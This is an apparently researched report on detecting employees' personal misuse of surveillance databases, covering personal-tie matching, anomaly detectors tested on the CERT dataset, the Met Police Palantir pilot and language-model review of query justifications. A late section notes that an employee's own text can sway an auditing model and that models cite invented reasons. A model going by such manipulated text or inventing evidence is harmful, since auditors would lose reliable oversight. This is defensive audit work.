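Personal-tie matching looks for evidence that an employee has a private interest in the person he searched for. The software compares each search term with a list of phone numbers, email addresses and home addresses connected to the employee, and sends an alert if it finds a match.

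Intelligence agencies already hold much of the information needed to check for personal ties. The US security clearance questionnaire asks for details of spouses, former spouses, people the applicant lives with, relatives, previous addresses and close foreign contacts. Police forces and companies usually know much less, perhaps only an employee's home address and an emergency contact.

A match on a full phone number is strong evidence because it is rarely a coincidence. If an agency had 30 phone numbers on file for each employee, the software would compare an employee's searches with only those 30 numbers, out of billions in use. Names are much less reliable, since an employee called John Smith might search for a different John Smith as part of his job.

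A match does not prove misuse. An employee might type his own number to test the system, or a real target might have called the employee's brother. In the second case, the employee should probably hand the search to a colleague, so the alert would be useful even if he had done nothing wrong.

The main weakness of checking searches against a list of an employee's personal ties is that the list will always be incomplete. It might include his wife's phone number but not the number of a second phone she bought last month, and it would usually lack recent acquaintances. An employee could also avoid a match by asking a colleague to run the search. Checking each search against the ties of everyone in the unit might reveal this, but it would produce more innocent matches and expose more of everyone's private life.

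The check would work well for the people at MI6 who used its database to find addresses for birthday cards, because their relatives would probably be in the vetting files. An on-screen warning might be enough to stop them. But someone determined to spy on his wife could learn from a warning which of her numbers the agency knew about, so a silent alert to an auditor would be safer.

### The intrusion on employees and their partners

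Employees agree to provide personal information when they apply for a clearance, but their partners and relatives usually have no say. Checking searches against this information uses it for a new purpose and creates a list that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people.

An agency can reduce the risk by storing fingerprints of the numbers, calculated with a hash function, instead of the numbers themselves. Hashing alone gives little protection, because there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers and a thief with a modern computer could calculate the fingerprint of every one in less than an hour. The software should therefore mix a secret key into each calculation, and a separate office should hold the key, so that a thief who stole only the list could not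 work out the numbers.

Alerts can also reveal things that an employee's managers have no right to know, such as a new relationship or a divorce. The alerts should therefore go to a small team outside the employee's chain of command. At first, that team should need to see only the search and the type of tie, such as "former spouse". It could look at the full file if the employee's explanation was unsatisfactory.

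People may also declare less. An analyst who knows that the agency will check his searches against his list of foreign contacts may leave out the woman he has started seeing. The agency would then lose information it needs for vetting, as well as the tie it was most likely to need when checking his searches.

For these reasons, it makes sense to start with information that the agency already holds and that changes slowly, such as an employee's own numbers, his address and his spouse's details. The intrusion is modest and the matches are easy to interpret. Searching employees' phone records or social media accounts for undeclared lovers would be much harder to justify, because the agency would carry out many searches, mostly on people who had done nothing wrong, to detect a few improper ones.

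### Four NSA cases

The table shows how the three checks would probably have worked in four of the NSA cases, based on the inspector general's short descriptions and assuming that the agency had accurate records of its analysts' assignments.

| Case | Fixed rules | Work reason | Personal tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: own home number and foreign girlfriend's | Blocked his number but allowed hers | Probably flags both | Catches his number, and hers only if declared |
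| 8: American former girlfriend's six email addresses | Catches them if the system knows that they belong to an American | Probably flags them | Probably misses them |
| 9: foreign girlfriend's number and name, and his own name | Misses her; might catch his name | Probably flags them | Catches his name, and hers only if declared |
| 11: wife's communications | Catches them if the system identifies her as a protected American | Probably flags them | Catches them if her details are on file |

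The check for a work reason covers the most cases. None of the four men seems to have had an assignment that would have led him to these people, so no short chain should have connected the men to them. But the check would also flag many honest searches with no record to explain them, so an auditor might not have reached these four in time.

In case 1, the system blocked the man's search for his own home number, but no one appears to have asked him why he had entered it. If the block had also alerted an auditor, the auditor could have looked at his other searches and found his girlfriend's number years before he disclosed it.

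Case 9 offered a similar clue, because the employee searched for his own name as well as his girlfriend's number. A match on a name is weaker evidence than a match on a phone number. Still, an analyst's search for his own name justifies a question, and an auditor who asked could then have examined the employee's other searches. If the employee had declared his girlfriend as a foreign contact, the software could have flagged her number the first time he entered it.

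Checking the search term against his wife's number would have been the most direct way to catch the man in case 11. He could hardly have had an innocent explanation for that search, though he might have had one for searching for an unfamiliar number. The auditors found him through the logs anyway, so the check would have made detection faster and more certain.

Checking for personal ties would have helped least in case 8, since a former girlfriend is unlikely to be in the file unless the couple had lived together. The searches broke a fixed rule, so the reviewers did not need to know about the relationship.

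## Statistical detection of unusual behaviour by staff

An agency can also use statistical detectors to compare an employee's searches with what he and his colleagues normally do, which doesn't require a case file or a list of his relatives. But unusual behaviour is often innocent, and most of the published evidence for these detectors comes from simulated companies.

### Baselines and peer groups

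A baseline is a summary of normal activity, such as how many searches an employee runs per day and how much that number varies. A detector usually calculates one baseline from the employee's past activity and another from a peer group of people with similar jobs. It compares new activity with both and produces an anomaly score, which is higher for more unusual activity.

To do this, the software first has to turn log entries into numbers, called features. Four kinds suit a query log:

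| Feature | Suspicious example | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 300 searches in a day instead of the usual 40 | A new case with a long list of numbers |
| Hours | Searches at 11 p.m. by someone on the day shift | A crisis in another time zone |
| Subjects outside assigned work | A shipping analyst looks up a private number in his home town | Helping a colleague |
| Repeated returns to one person | The same number every few days for months | Following an assigned target |

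Comparing an employee with peers works even for new staff, who have no past activity. It can also expose misuse that has gone on so long that it looks normal for that employee. Comparing an employee with their own history is more useful when their job is unlike anyone else's.

### A worked example

Suppose an analyst looks up one person 14 times in a month. For each colleague, the software finds the person they looked up most often and counts those searches. The average is 2, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the counts are spread, is 3. The analyst's standardised score is his distance from the average divided by the standard deviation:

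(14 − 2) ÷ 3 = 4

If the counts followed a bell curve, about one analyst in 30,000 would score 4 or more. But search counts rarely follow one, because they cannot fall below zero and a few people have very high counts. Whatever the shape of the distribution, at most one analyst in 17 can score this high. The true share could be anywhere in between, so an agency would have to measure it on its own logs before deciding which scores should trigger an alert.

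The score also depends heavily on the comparison:

| Compared with | Average | Standard deviation | Score for 14 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in his section | 2 | 3 | 4.0 |
| His own past year | 9 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Colleagues who each follow a single target | 12 | 5 | 0.4 |

If a member of staff has been checking on his ex-wife all year, 14 searches for her look fairly ordinary compared with his own history. Comparing a member of staff with his whole section raises a false alarm if his job is to follow one target.

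Excluding searches for assigned work from the count would help. If the software counted only searches for people with no recorded link to the analyst's cases, his colleagues might average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and his 14 searches would score 23. This needs the case records that explanation-based auditing uses, but the calculation is still simple. *The Cert Dataset Decade* (2026), a review of research on a widely used test dataset, likewise finds that the choice of features affects detection more than the complexity of the model.

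Small peer groups can hide even extreme behaviour. Suppose a unit has ten analysts and the software includes the suspect when it calculates the average and standard deviation. If the other nine each run 2 searches and he runs 14, the average is 3.2 and the standard deviation is 3.6, so his score, the number of standard deviations above the average, is 3. If he runs 1,000 searches, his score is still 3, because his own searches inflate the standard deviation. An alarm set at 4 would never go off. The software should therefore leave each employee out of his own comparison group and combine small units that do similar work.

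### The main types of model

A standardised score measures one feature at a time. More complex models can detect unusual combinations of features. For example, they can flag an analyst whose search volume and hours are normal but whose evening searches all concern one number.

An isolation forest repeatedly splits the records at random, for example into analysts with more or fewer than 50 searches a day, until each record is alone. Unusual records usually take fewer splits to isolate, so they get a higher anomaly score.

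Sequence models estimate which action is likely to come next. An analyst might usually open a case file, read a report and then search for a number mentioned in it. The model would assign a lower probability to a search that follows neither a case file nor a report. The simplest sequence models use only the last one or two actions, while transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can use much longer histories. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) describes a transformer that learns only from normal behaviour and flags departures from it.

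An autoencoder is a neural network that is trained to compress a record of activity into a few values and then rebuild the original from them. After training on ordinary days, it rebuilds ordinary days well. Suppose an analyst runs 40 daytime searches and then searches for one number 14 times late in the evening. The network might reproduce the 40 accurately but rebuild only one or two of the evening searches. The difference between the original and the rebuilt version is the anomaly score.

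Models that learn an analyst's routine need training data free of misuse. If an analyst was already looking up his ex-wife during the training period, the model may treat those searches as normal. A supervised model avoids this by learning from examples labelled as proper or improper, but an agency with a dozen confirmed cases of misuse has far too few to train one.

Graph models use links between people, devices and records, and flag new links that seem unlikely. Other systems combine several weak signals into one risk score. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) uses a formula in which a new signal of weight *w* raises the current risk *r* to 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*). If a late search has already raised an analyst's risk to 0.4 and a search outside his assignment adds a signal of 0.5, the new risk is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, which is enough for an alert.

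In Canale's system, the risk then halves every six hours. That may suit a cyberattack that unfolds within a day, but if an employee looked up his ex-wife every Sunday, his risk would fall close to zero before each new search. A detector for personal misuse would need to take account of searches made over months or years.

### The CERT dataset

Organisations rarely share logs of their own employees' misconduct, so researchers mostly test their detectors on synthetic data. The most widely used is the CERT insider-threat dataset from Carnegie Mellon University. Glasser and Lindauer (2013) generated it for a research programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and describe it in *Bridging the Gap*. It imitates about 500 days of computer logs from a large organisation. Their software simulates employees with friendships, interests, personalities and varying job satisfaction, and adds a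 few malicious insiders whose stories the developers wrote with advice from counterintelligence experts.

In one story, an employee becomes angry with the company after layoffs hit his group, and he uploads documents to Dropbox for personal gain. The logs record his colleagues disappearing from the staff directory, his arrival times becoming less regular, and then the uploads. In another, a user logs into someone else's computer, looks for interesting files and emails them home.

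These insiders leave several kinds of traces, whereas an analyst who looks up his ex-wife may leave a single log entry. The dataset records logons, emails, web visits, files and removable devices, but not searches of a database of people. A good result on this dataset is therefore only indirect evidence that a detector would find LOVEINT.

The share of insiders varies greatly between versions of the CERT dataset. Version r4.2 has 70 among 1,000 employees (7 percent), while r6.2 has five among 4,000 (about 0.1 percent). *The Cert Dataset Decade* found that most studies use r4.2, which the review describes as less realistic and a cause of inflated results. Even in r4.2, most of the insiders' days are normal. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) used a subset with 76,622 user-days, each covering one employee's activity on one day. Of these, 966 (1.26 percent) were malicious.

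Accuracy is a poor measure of success when so few days are malicious. *A novel deep synthesis-based insider intrusion detection (DS-IID) model* (2025) reports 97 percent accuracy on r4.2. On the subset above, software that never flagged anything would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

### Detection results from 2025 and 2026

It is more informative to report how many insiders a detector finds and how many false alarms it raises. Canale did this for several methods on r4.2:

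| Method | Share of 70 insider cases found | False positives per day |
|---|---|---|
| Short sequence model | 100% | 12,399 |
| Individual baselines | 89% | 291 |
| Combined signals, including linked people and devices | 47% | 5.4 |
| Combined signals about one person | 46% | 1.5 |
| Isolation forest | 17% | 23 |

The sequence model found every insider but raised about 12 false alarms a day for each of the 1,000 or so employees. Combining signals cut the false alarms to a number one person could investigate, but it missed more than half the insiders.

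The simple baselines did better than the table suggests. When Canale kept only their highest scores, allowing up to ten false positives a day, the baselines still found 53 percent of the insiders, slightly more than either combined method. But Canale used the correct answers to find that cut-off, and an agency would not have those answers.

The full system in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* raised 6.32 false positives a day, about as many as Canale's combined signals, while a simpler version raised nearly 80. The comparison with Canale is rough, because 76,622 user-days is far less than 1,000 employees would produce in 17 months, and fewer user-days mean fewer chances of a false alarm. The study also calls the simulated CERT data a real enterprise dataset, which overstates how well its result would hold outside a simulation.

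A method can also have few false positives because it detects almost nothing. The same study tried turning each day's activity into a short description and flagging the most unusual ones. This produced 0.42 false positives a day and practically no detections.

### Why these results may not carry over

Glasser and Lindauer acknowledged that they chose most of the settings for their synthetic data ad hoc because they had no comparable real logs. They also acknowledged that the result was much cleaner than the real data the DARPA programme later used. In their example, synthetic data can show whether software finds employees who use USB drives more than 99.9 percent of their colleagues do, but not whether those employees are more likely to be malicious. Similarly, a synthetic query log could show that a detector finds everyone who looks up one person 14 times, but not how many of them are spying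 on a former partner.

The CERT dataset is also old. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which presents a newer synthetic benchmark, points out that it lacks Slack conversations and other records that modern offices produce in large quantities.

Some studies also give the model information that an agency would not have. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) trained an autoencoder on the malicious users' normal behaviour before and after their attacks. Selecting that data required knowing who the insiders were and when they had acted, which a real detector is supposed to find out.

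*Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) combines a graph model with a sequence model. Its test on r6.2 used only records from insiders, with 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing. The test therefore did not measure whether the model could pick out an insider among thousands of honest employees, and the model could be trained and tested on records from the same people.

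Intrusion detection, a related field, has similar problems. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that splitting records at random puts future behaviour into the training data, and that choosing an alarm threshold on the test data fits the detector to the test. In an audit of search logs, a random split might train the model on an analyst's searches for his ex-wife from Tuesday and Thursday, then test it on those from Wednesday.

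*Facade* (2024) describes a stricter way to test an insider-threat detector. All the test events come after the training period. The researchers also randomly remove half of the users and resources from the training data, and test only on events that involve at least one of those removed. A model that has merely memorised particular users and resources will therefore do badly.

Detectors also have difficulty with unfamiliar kinds of misuse. *Chimera* (2025), which simulates employees with language models, examines this by training detectors on one scenario or dataset and testing them on another. Canale ran a similar test in a simulated technology company. The best system found 97 percent of attacks of the types its rules had been tuned on, but only 30 percent of those of types added later. A detector tuned to find searches for former partners might be just as bad at finding an employee's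 search for a prospective tenant.

Canale also tested the methods on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The attackers were a red team, testers who break into a system to check its defences, so they were not real insiders either. Individual baselines found 37 percent of the 169 attack cases but raised about 32,000 false positives a day. The systems that combined signals raised three alerts a day and found no attacks. Adding a graph neural network produced one useful alert, which covered 19 of the cases, with 7.5 false positives a day.

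One reason for the failure is that honest employees constantly log in to computers they have never used before, as the red team did. To limit false alarms, Canale's system divides a signal's strength by 1 + *f*/10, where *f* is the number of times that type of signal occurs per day. A signal of 0.8 therefore has a weight of 0.4 if its type occurs ten times a day, but only 0.00025 if it occurs 32,000 times. The login records also contained no other kind of activity that could have confirmed the suspicion. An audit that relies on the query log alone could have the same problem, since analysts look up new people all the time.

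Better tests would need logs of real misuse. Carnegie Mellon's CERT division keeps more than 1,000 case studies of real insiders, according to *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020), but Glasser and Lindauer described technical logs of real insider attacks as rare or non-existent.

A compromise is to mix invented misuse with real activity. Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues (2014), in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, wrote their test cases as episodes of a fictional crime series. They matched each character to a real user with a similar job and added the character's actions to that user's records. The data therefore keeps the irregularities of normal workplace activity, but how realistic the misuse is depends on the script.

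### The Metropolitan Police pilot

Since late 2025, London's Metropolitan Police has analysed data to look for misconduct among its staff, in a pilot with the American software company Palantir. The force began the pilot after a BBC documentary exposed serious problems in its culture. Computer Weekly obtained the force's data protection assessment, and its *Met Palantir pilot* (2026) reports that the system was designed to calculate about 90 measures from 90 data sources and covers more than 50,000 employees.

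The force's reasoning resembles that behind anomaly detection. A spokesperson quoted in Police Professional's *MPS confirms the use of AI to spot potential misconduct* (2026) said there was evidence that failings in standards correlate with high levels of sickness, absence or overtime. Such a correlation can help a force decide whom to look at first, but many people who take a lot of sick leave do so only because they are ill.

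In April 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced the results of a week of targeted work with the system and other tools:

| Subject | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Serious corruption and crime | Two officers arrested, two more suspended and under investigation |
| Abuse of the shift-rostering system for personal or financial gain | 98 officers under assessment for misconduct, about 500 prevention notices |
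| Breaches of the office attendance policy | 42 senior leaders under assessment |
| Undeclared membership of the Freemasons | 12 officers under investigation, 30 prevention notices |

These numbers are some evidence that combining scattered records can quickly reveal possible misconduct, but weaker evidence that statistical baselines are useful. Without modelling normal behaviour, the force can find a senior officer who rarely comes to work by comparing building records with its rule that operational officers attend for at least 80 percent of their working time.

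The force did not report how many people the system had flagged wrongly, and most of the listed cases were still being assessed or investigated. It mentioned misuse of police systems among the serious matters but did not say whether anyone had looked up a partner or how the software had found the misuse. The pilot therefore can't show how well such a system detects personal searches.

The best-documented individual case also had little to do with search logs. In October 2026 the force dismissed James Deller, the head of its volunteer officers, for using his work phone to copy intimate images that a woman had sent to his personal phone. Hits Radio's *Chief of Met volunteer force fired over intimate images after Palantir probe* reports that investigators combined Palantir's software with lawful monitoring of work devices. It's unclear which of the two first raised suspicion.

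The force had little time to measure errors before it acted on the results. On 12 March, about six weeks before the April announcement, its assessment recorded that the core product was not yet available for testing. The assessment also listed access logging for the new system as planned but not yet in place. An employee who misused the colleagues' health and disciplinary records it held might therefore have been hard to trace.

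The force decided not to consult its staff, although its data protection officer later recommended telling them what the project was for. In April the Metropolitan Police Federation, which represents more than 30,000 officers, said no one had told it about the use of AI. It warned members about taking work phones home, according to Police Professional's *Metropolitan Police Federation warns officers not to take work phones home* (2026). If many officers leave their phones at work, the software will have less data on them, and a phone left there will no longer indicate unusual behaviour.

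In May the mayor's office blocked a £50 million contract with Palantir because the force had not run a sufficiently competitive procurement process, but it then allowed the pilot to run for another 12 months (Police Professional, 2026, *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot*). On 2 December Palantir's UK chief told a London Assembly committee that the pilot was still running and focused on "integrity problems within the Met" (Jaffer, 2026, *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns*).

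### Two NSA cases

Case 4 on the NSA's list would give a statistical detector much more activity to analyse than case 8. The man in case 4 tasked nine women's numbers over about five years, while the man in case 8 searched for his former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day.

Nine numbers in five years, fewer than two a year, would hardly change the total for an analyst whose job includes tasking. Comparing his activity with his own history would not help much either, because the misuse went on for so long that it would have become part of his baseline. He also tasked the numbers that one woman's phone had been in contact with, which is a normal technique for expanding an investigation.

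A feature based on results would have a better chance. Software could count the tasked numbers whose calls an analyst kept listening to for months without writing a report. If his colleagues had one such number on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, having nine would give him a score of (9 − 1) ÷ 1.5, or about 5.3. That would be a good reason to ask him about them. But he would reach a score of 4 only with the seventh number, quite possibly years after the first. The software would also have to keep counting for all five years, even when he changed posts.

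In case 8, there was no history to compare the searches with. Canale's detectors used the first 30 days of the CERT data as a baseline for normal behaviour and did not score activity from that period, so they would not have flagged a search on someone's first day.

The software could instead compare the man with other new users. But six searches is not many, and a beginner might well run that many to try out the system, as he said he was doing. The searches would look more unusual if the software linked all six addresses to one person with no connection to his unit's work. The actual audit needed neither method, because the searches broke a fixed rule.

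Case 9 is the best fit for the example of repeated returns. The employee searched for his girlfriend's number many times and told the NSA that he got only one result about her. It is odd for an analyst to keep returning to a number that yields almost nothing, unless someone has assigned it to him. A check for this pattern could have flagged him even though his girlfriend was a foreigner.

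## Language models that read queries and their justifications

A statistical detector might have flagged the repeated searches in case 9, but it could not have assessed the employee's explanation that he was checking his girlfriend for security reasons. A language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a justification alongside the search term and the case file and assess whether it fits them.

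FBI justifications suit this approach because employees write them in their own words. Until autumn 2021, they could pick a reason, such as contact with the target of lawful surveillance, from a menu. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, the bureau dropped the menu after the FISA Court questioned whether a menu choice counted as a statement of facts.

A model can also find work-related reasons for a query that a search for matching records would miss. Suppose an agent's memo says that a target's cousin has "a new Detroit number ending in 0142", and an employee queries the full number. Software that looks for that number in call records would find no link to the target, but a model that reads the memo could, which would spare an honest employee a false alarm.

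There appears to be no public test of a language model on real intelligence queries. The available evidence comes from bank loans, requests for company data and simulated office logs.

### A worked review

Consider two invented log entries, one from employee 48213, whose search appeared earlier, and one from employee 50977:

| | Employee 48213 | Employee 50977 |
|---|---|---|
| Query term | +1 313 555 0142 | +1 313 555 0177 |
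| Written justification | Number exchanged six calls with the target of an open counterintelligence case between 2 and 9 May. Likely to hold messages about the target's US contacts. | Number exchanged four calls with the target of an open counterintelligence case between 10 and 16 May. Likely to hold messages about the target's travel plans. |
| Case named on the approval form | 117 | 131 |
| Attorney approval | Yes | Yes |

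The second number belongs to the employee's ex-wife, and the four calls never took place. Nothing in the two entries shows which justification is false.

To review the second search, the audit software gives the model the log entry, the approval form, the query standard and the FBI's guidance on that standard. It adds the target's call records, the agents' memos and the list of assigned staff from the file on case 131. Each record has a number, an author and a date.

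The software prompts the model to split the justification into factual claims and name the record that supports or contradicts each one. If the file contains no relevant record, the model must answer "missing information". It must separately judge whether the claims, if true, would meet the query standard. The software doesn't have the model decide whether the employee is guilty of misuse, because the case file can't show why the employee ran the query.

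The model returns this answer:

| Claim | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The employee works on case 131 | Supported | Record 1, staff list |
| The phone in question belongs to the target | Supported | Record 3, subscriber details |
| The number exchanged four calls with that phone between 10 and 16 May | Contradicted | Record 14, call records for 1 to 18 May, which do not contain the number |
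| The facts would meet the query standard if true | Yes | Query standard and guidance |

Ordinary software then confirms that record 14 exists and that the number is not in it. The answer goes to an auditor outside the employee's office, who opens the record and looks for an innocent explanation. The target may have a second phone whose records are stored elsewhere, or the employee may have copied the wrong number. The auditor asks the employee where he saw the calls. If he can't say, she looks at his other searches and checks whether the number appears in his personnel file.

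The model could have answered only the last question from the log entry and approval form alone, and the answer would have been yes. A model at the Justice Department would therefore also need the case file. The FBI's own auditors could supply the file more easily, but they are less independent.

If employee 50977 had instead claimed that an informant linked the number to the target, and no memo mentioned the informant, the model's correct answer would have been "missing information". Like the automatic checks, the model could not tell an invented tip from a real one that nobody had recorded yet.

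### Tests on loan applications and data requests

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) reports the closest published test, which used Claude Opus 4.8 to check corporate loan applications at Erste Bank in Austria against the bank's lending policy. The model first extracted the rules from the policy, and Voboril kept 36 of them. It then compared each application with one rule at a time and gave a verdict with evidence.

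The test covered 11 real applications, which made 396 checks:

| Verdict | Checks |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 290 |
| Policy exception (a permitted deviation that staff must declare) | 41 |
| Not compliant | 38 |
| Missing information | 25 |
| Needs human review | 2 |

Bank staff already knew of 13 policy exceptions in these applications, and the model correctly marked 11. In one of the two misses, it identified the exception but marked the rule as met because the application had already disclosed the exception. In the other, it did not determine whether some loan conditions belonged to the new loan or an earlier one. An intelligence audit could have the same problem if a case file mixed the call records of two targets.

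The model also found problems that the bank's reviewers had overlooked, such as missing collateral, so 11 out of 13 is not a detection rate for all the exceptions. Nobody knows how many there were. The number of false alarms is also unknown, because an expert examined only selected findings. Voboril reports that the model tended to flag too much.

Most of the "missing information" verdicts arose because the policy referred to documents that the model did not have. An FBI audit would probably produce many such verdicts too, since the evidence for a search may be in another agency's report or a colleague's notes.

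Models can also be too lenient. Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance*, gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 14 invented requests for company data. The model had to approve each request, deny it or approve it with conditions. It got 10 right and was too lenient on the other four. For example, it conditionally approved a request for customer data that it should have denied because the request had no specific purpose.

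The researchers then added fixed rules, such as denying any request without a stated purpose, and the score rose to 13 out of 14. But they measured the improvement on the same 14 cases, so it might be smaller on new ones. The rules also wouldn't have stopped employee 50977, who stated a specific purpose and had the required approval. He lied about the facts, and the model in this test did not have to check facts against a case file.

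### Tests on simulated office logs

Other researchers have tested language models on the CERT dataset of simulated office logs. These tests measure whether a model can recognise suspicious activity, such as copying files to a USB drive, but not whether it can judge a written justification.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RedChronos*, gave several models the same instructions and asked them to label log entries as malicious or normal. The table shows the results for five models on two versions of the dataset:

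| Model | Malicious entries found, r4.2 | Normal entries flagged, r4.2 | Malicious entries found, r5.2 | Normal entries flagged, r5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.7% | 2.2% | 98.5% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.9% | 16.0% | 80.4% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 99.1% | 16.3% | 99.3% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 93.7% | 42.6% | 99.7% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.1% | 64.4% | 99.9% | 63.1% |

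On r4.2, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama found almost the same share of malicious entries, but Llama flagged about 29 times as many normal ones. The 32B model's false alarm rate fell from 16.3 to 1.9 percent between two versions of essentially the same simulation. An agency would therefore have to test its chosen model on its own logs rather than rely on a published error rate.

The best results compare well with those of older methods such as DeepLog, a neural network that learns normal sequences of log entries. On r4.2, DeepLog found 71.5 percent of the malicious entries and flagged 33.5 percent of the normal ones. But Li and colleagues had refined the instructions on 4,000 entries from r4.2, one of the datasets they reported results on. Their percentages also imply that malicious entries made up about a quarter of the r4.2 test entries and over 40 percent of the r5.2 test entries, far more than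 in a real office.

The complete RedChronos system combines the votes of several models and gives more weight to models that did well in earlier tests. On each dataset, its published results are identical to those of the best single model, so the experiment shows no benefit from voting. Security staff at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company that uses the system, analyse about 90 percent fewer log entries than before. Li and colleagues do not report how many real threats were among the entries that staff no longer read.

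Dividing the task into steps may help. In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026) first had models label raw log entries without examples. The best F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are real, was about 31 percent. In their two-step method, one model turns every ten consecutive events into 17 risk scores, such as scores for activity outside working hours or outside the person's job. Another model then identifies malicious groups of events from the sequence of scores. On r5.2, this method scored 11.4 percentage points higher than an earlier system of cooperating models, which had found every attack but raised many false alarms.

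However, all the activity in the test came from the 99 simulated insiders and none from honest employees, and 46 percent of the sampled groups of events were malicious. The researchers had also selected each insider's longest burst of malicious activity and told the second model to expect bursts, which would not include a single search for an ex-wife.

Most of the models in the log tests are small or old by current standards, and newer ones would probably do better. But a better model would still need a case file, because it could not tell from employee 50977's log entry alone that the four calls never happened.

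### Inconsistent verdicts and invented reasons

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so two employees with equally good reasons for a search could be treated differently. Al Mandalawi and colleagues ran their 14 cases five times and got stable decisions on 13. At that rate, about 650 of the FBI's 9,089 U.S. person queries in a year would get unstable decisions, though 14 cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

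An agency could run each review several times and send the search to a person whenever the verdicts differ. This would catch errors that vary between runs, but not a mistake that every run makes. If the model never receives the target's call records, for example, it could accept employee 50977's story in every run.

Models also give convincing reasons that are false. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which tested models on the work of the Polish board that hears appeals over public contracts, describes the models' tendency to cite irrelevant or non-existent legal provisions. The researchers reduced this risk by restricting the model to provisions and facts it had already extracted from the documents.

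The worked review follows the same principle by requiring a record number for every claim. Software can easily detect a citation of a record that doesn't exist, but somebody usually has to read a real record to see that it doesn't support the claim, for example because it is a memo about a different phone number.

An invented reason is more dangerous when it clears a search than when it flags one. If the model wrongly reports that record 14 contradicts an honest employee, the auditor will open the record and find the mistake. If it wrongly reports that record 14 confirms the calls to the ex-wife, the search may never reach an auditor, so the software should check citations for cleared searches too.

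### Records that the employee wrote

As with the automatic checks, an employee could add the supporting record himself. If employee 50977 wrote a memo about the informant the day before his search, the memo, the justification and the lawyer's approval would agree, but all three would depend on his own account.

A model that sees the author and date of each record could point this out to the auditor. Such a memo would be normal for an agent who handles informants, so it would justify asking the informant's other contacts in the bureau about it, but not accusing the agent. Call records from a phone company are much better evidence because the employee can't easily change them.

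Text written by the person under review can also sway the model's verdict, so a favourable verdict should never be the only safeguard.

### Secret precedents

Whether a set of facts justifies a search depends partly on earlier decisions. For the FBI, many of these decisions are in classified notices of violations that the Justice Department sends to the FISA Court. Commercial models are not trained on classified documents. Their training data might cover the published query standard but not how the court and the department have applied it to, for example, a phone number found in a suspect's contacts.

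In 2022 the Inspector General found that without a searchable collection of these notices, the FBI's lawyers could also struggle to tell whether a similar incident had set a precedent. Since June 2025 the Justice Department has given the FBI's auditors copies of all new notices and of the court's responses. Software could add the most relevant ones to the material for each review.

A language model that reads queries and their justifications would have to run on a classified system, and models that run on such systems exist. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, the US government cleared models such as Anthropic's Claude for classified information after signing contracts with AI companies in 2025.

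The precedents also need dates. For example, an older notice about searches to find spam could lead the model to flag searches the court has allowed since September 2024. Past approvals are even riskier to rely on. In 2021 the court called the FBI's interpretation of the query standard "unreasonably lenient", and a model trained on the bureau's decisions from that time might learn to be just as lenient.

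Facts matter more than precedents in detecting personal misuse. The model can recognize that a search based on four invented calls needs an explanation, even if it has no access to secret court opinions.

### Reading every search or only a sample

Alghamdi and colleagues considered it impractical to run their models on all the data. The logs of just 99 simulated insiders produced 3.4 million overlapping groups of events. At one minute per group, a model reviewing them one at a time would need about six and a half years. At the same speed, it could review the FBI's 9,089 U.S. person queries in a little over six days.

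Neither Voboril nor Li and colleagues report a cost per item in their published tests, so this estimate uses invented prices. AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than an average English word. Suppose the model reads 80,000 tokens at $5 per million and writes 2,000 tokens at $25 per million for one review. The review would cost $0.40 for reading and $0.05 for writing, or $0.45 in total. The same review would cost $50 if a person spent half an hour on it at $100 an hour.

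Reviewing the 9,089 queries would cost about $4,100 with the model and about $450,000 with human reviewers. A classified system would probably cost more to run, but even at ten times the price the model would be much cheaper. People have already been reviewing all of these queries, so the model would mainly provide an additional review with access to the case file.

The choice between reading everything and reading a sample matters more for searches labelled as foreign, most of which no one reviews. Suppose an agency runs 300,000 of them a year. Assume that the model flags 2 percent of all searches, including 40 percent of the personal ones, and that a human reviewer recognises 80 percent of the personal searches he reads:

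| Method | Searches that people read | Cost of review | Chance of catching one personal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read a random 5 percent | 15,000 | $750,000 | 4% |
| The model reads a random 5 percent, people read those it flags | 300 | About $22,000 | 1.6% |
| The model reads everything, people read those it flags | 6,000 | $435,000 | 32% |

In this example, the agency is eight times as likely to catch a personal search with the model as with human sampling, even though the model misses most of them. The model does better because it covers more searches, and human reviewers cannot catch a search outside their sample.

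The table leaves out the cost of writing the reasons. FBI employees do not have to justify searches labelled as foreign, so the model would have little to read now. If each reason took two minutes to write, 300,000 reasons would take 10,000 hours and cost $1 million at the same hourly rate, more than twice the cost of the review. The FBI could avoid most of this cost by asking for reasons only when the model finds no link between the search term and the employee's cases.

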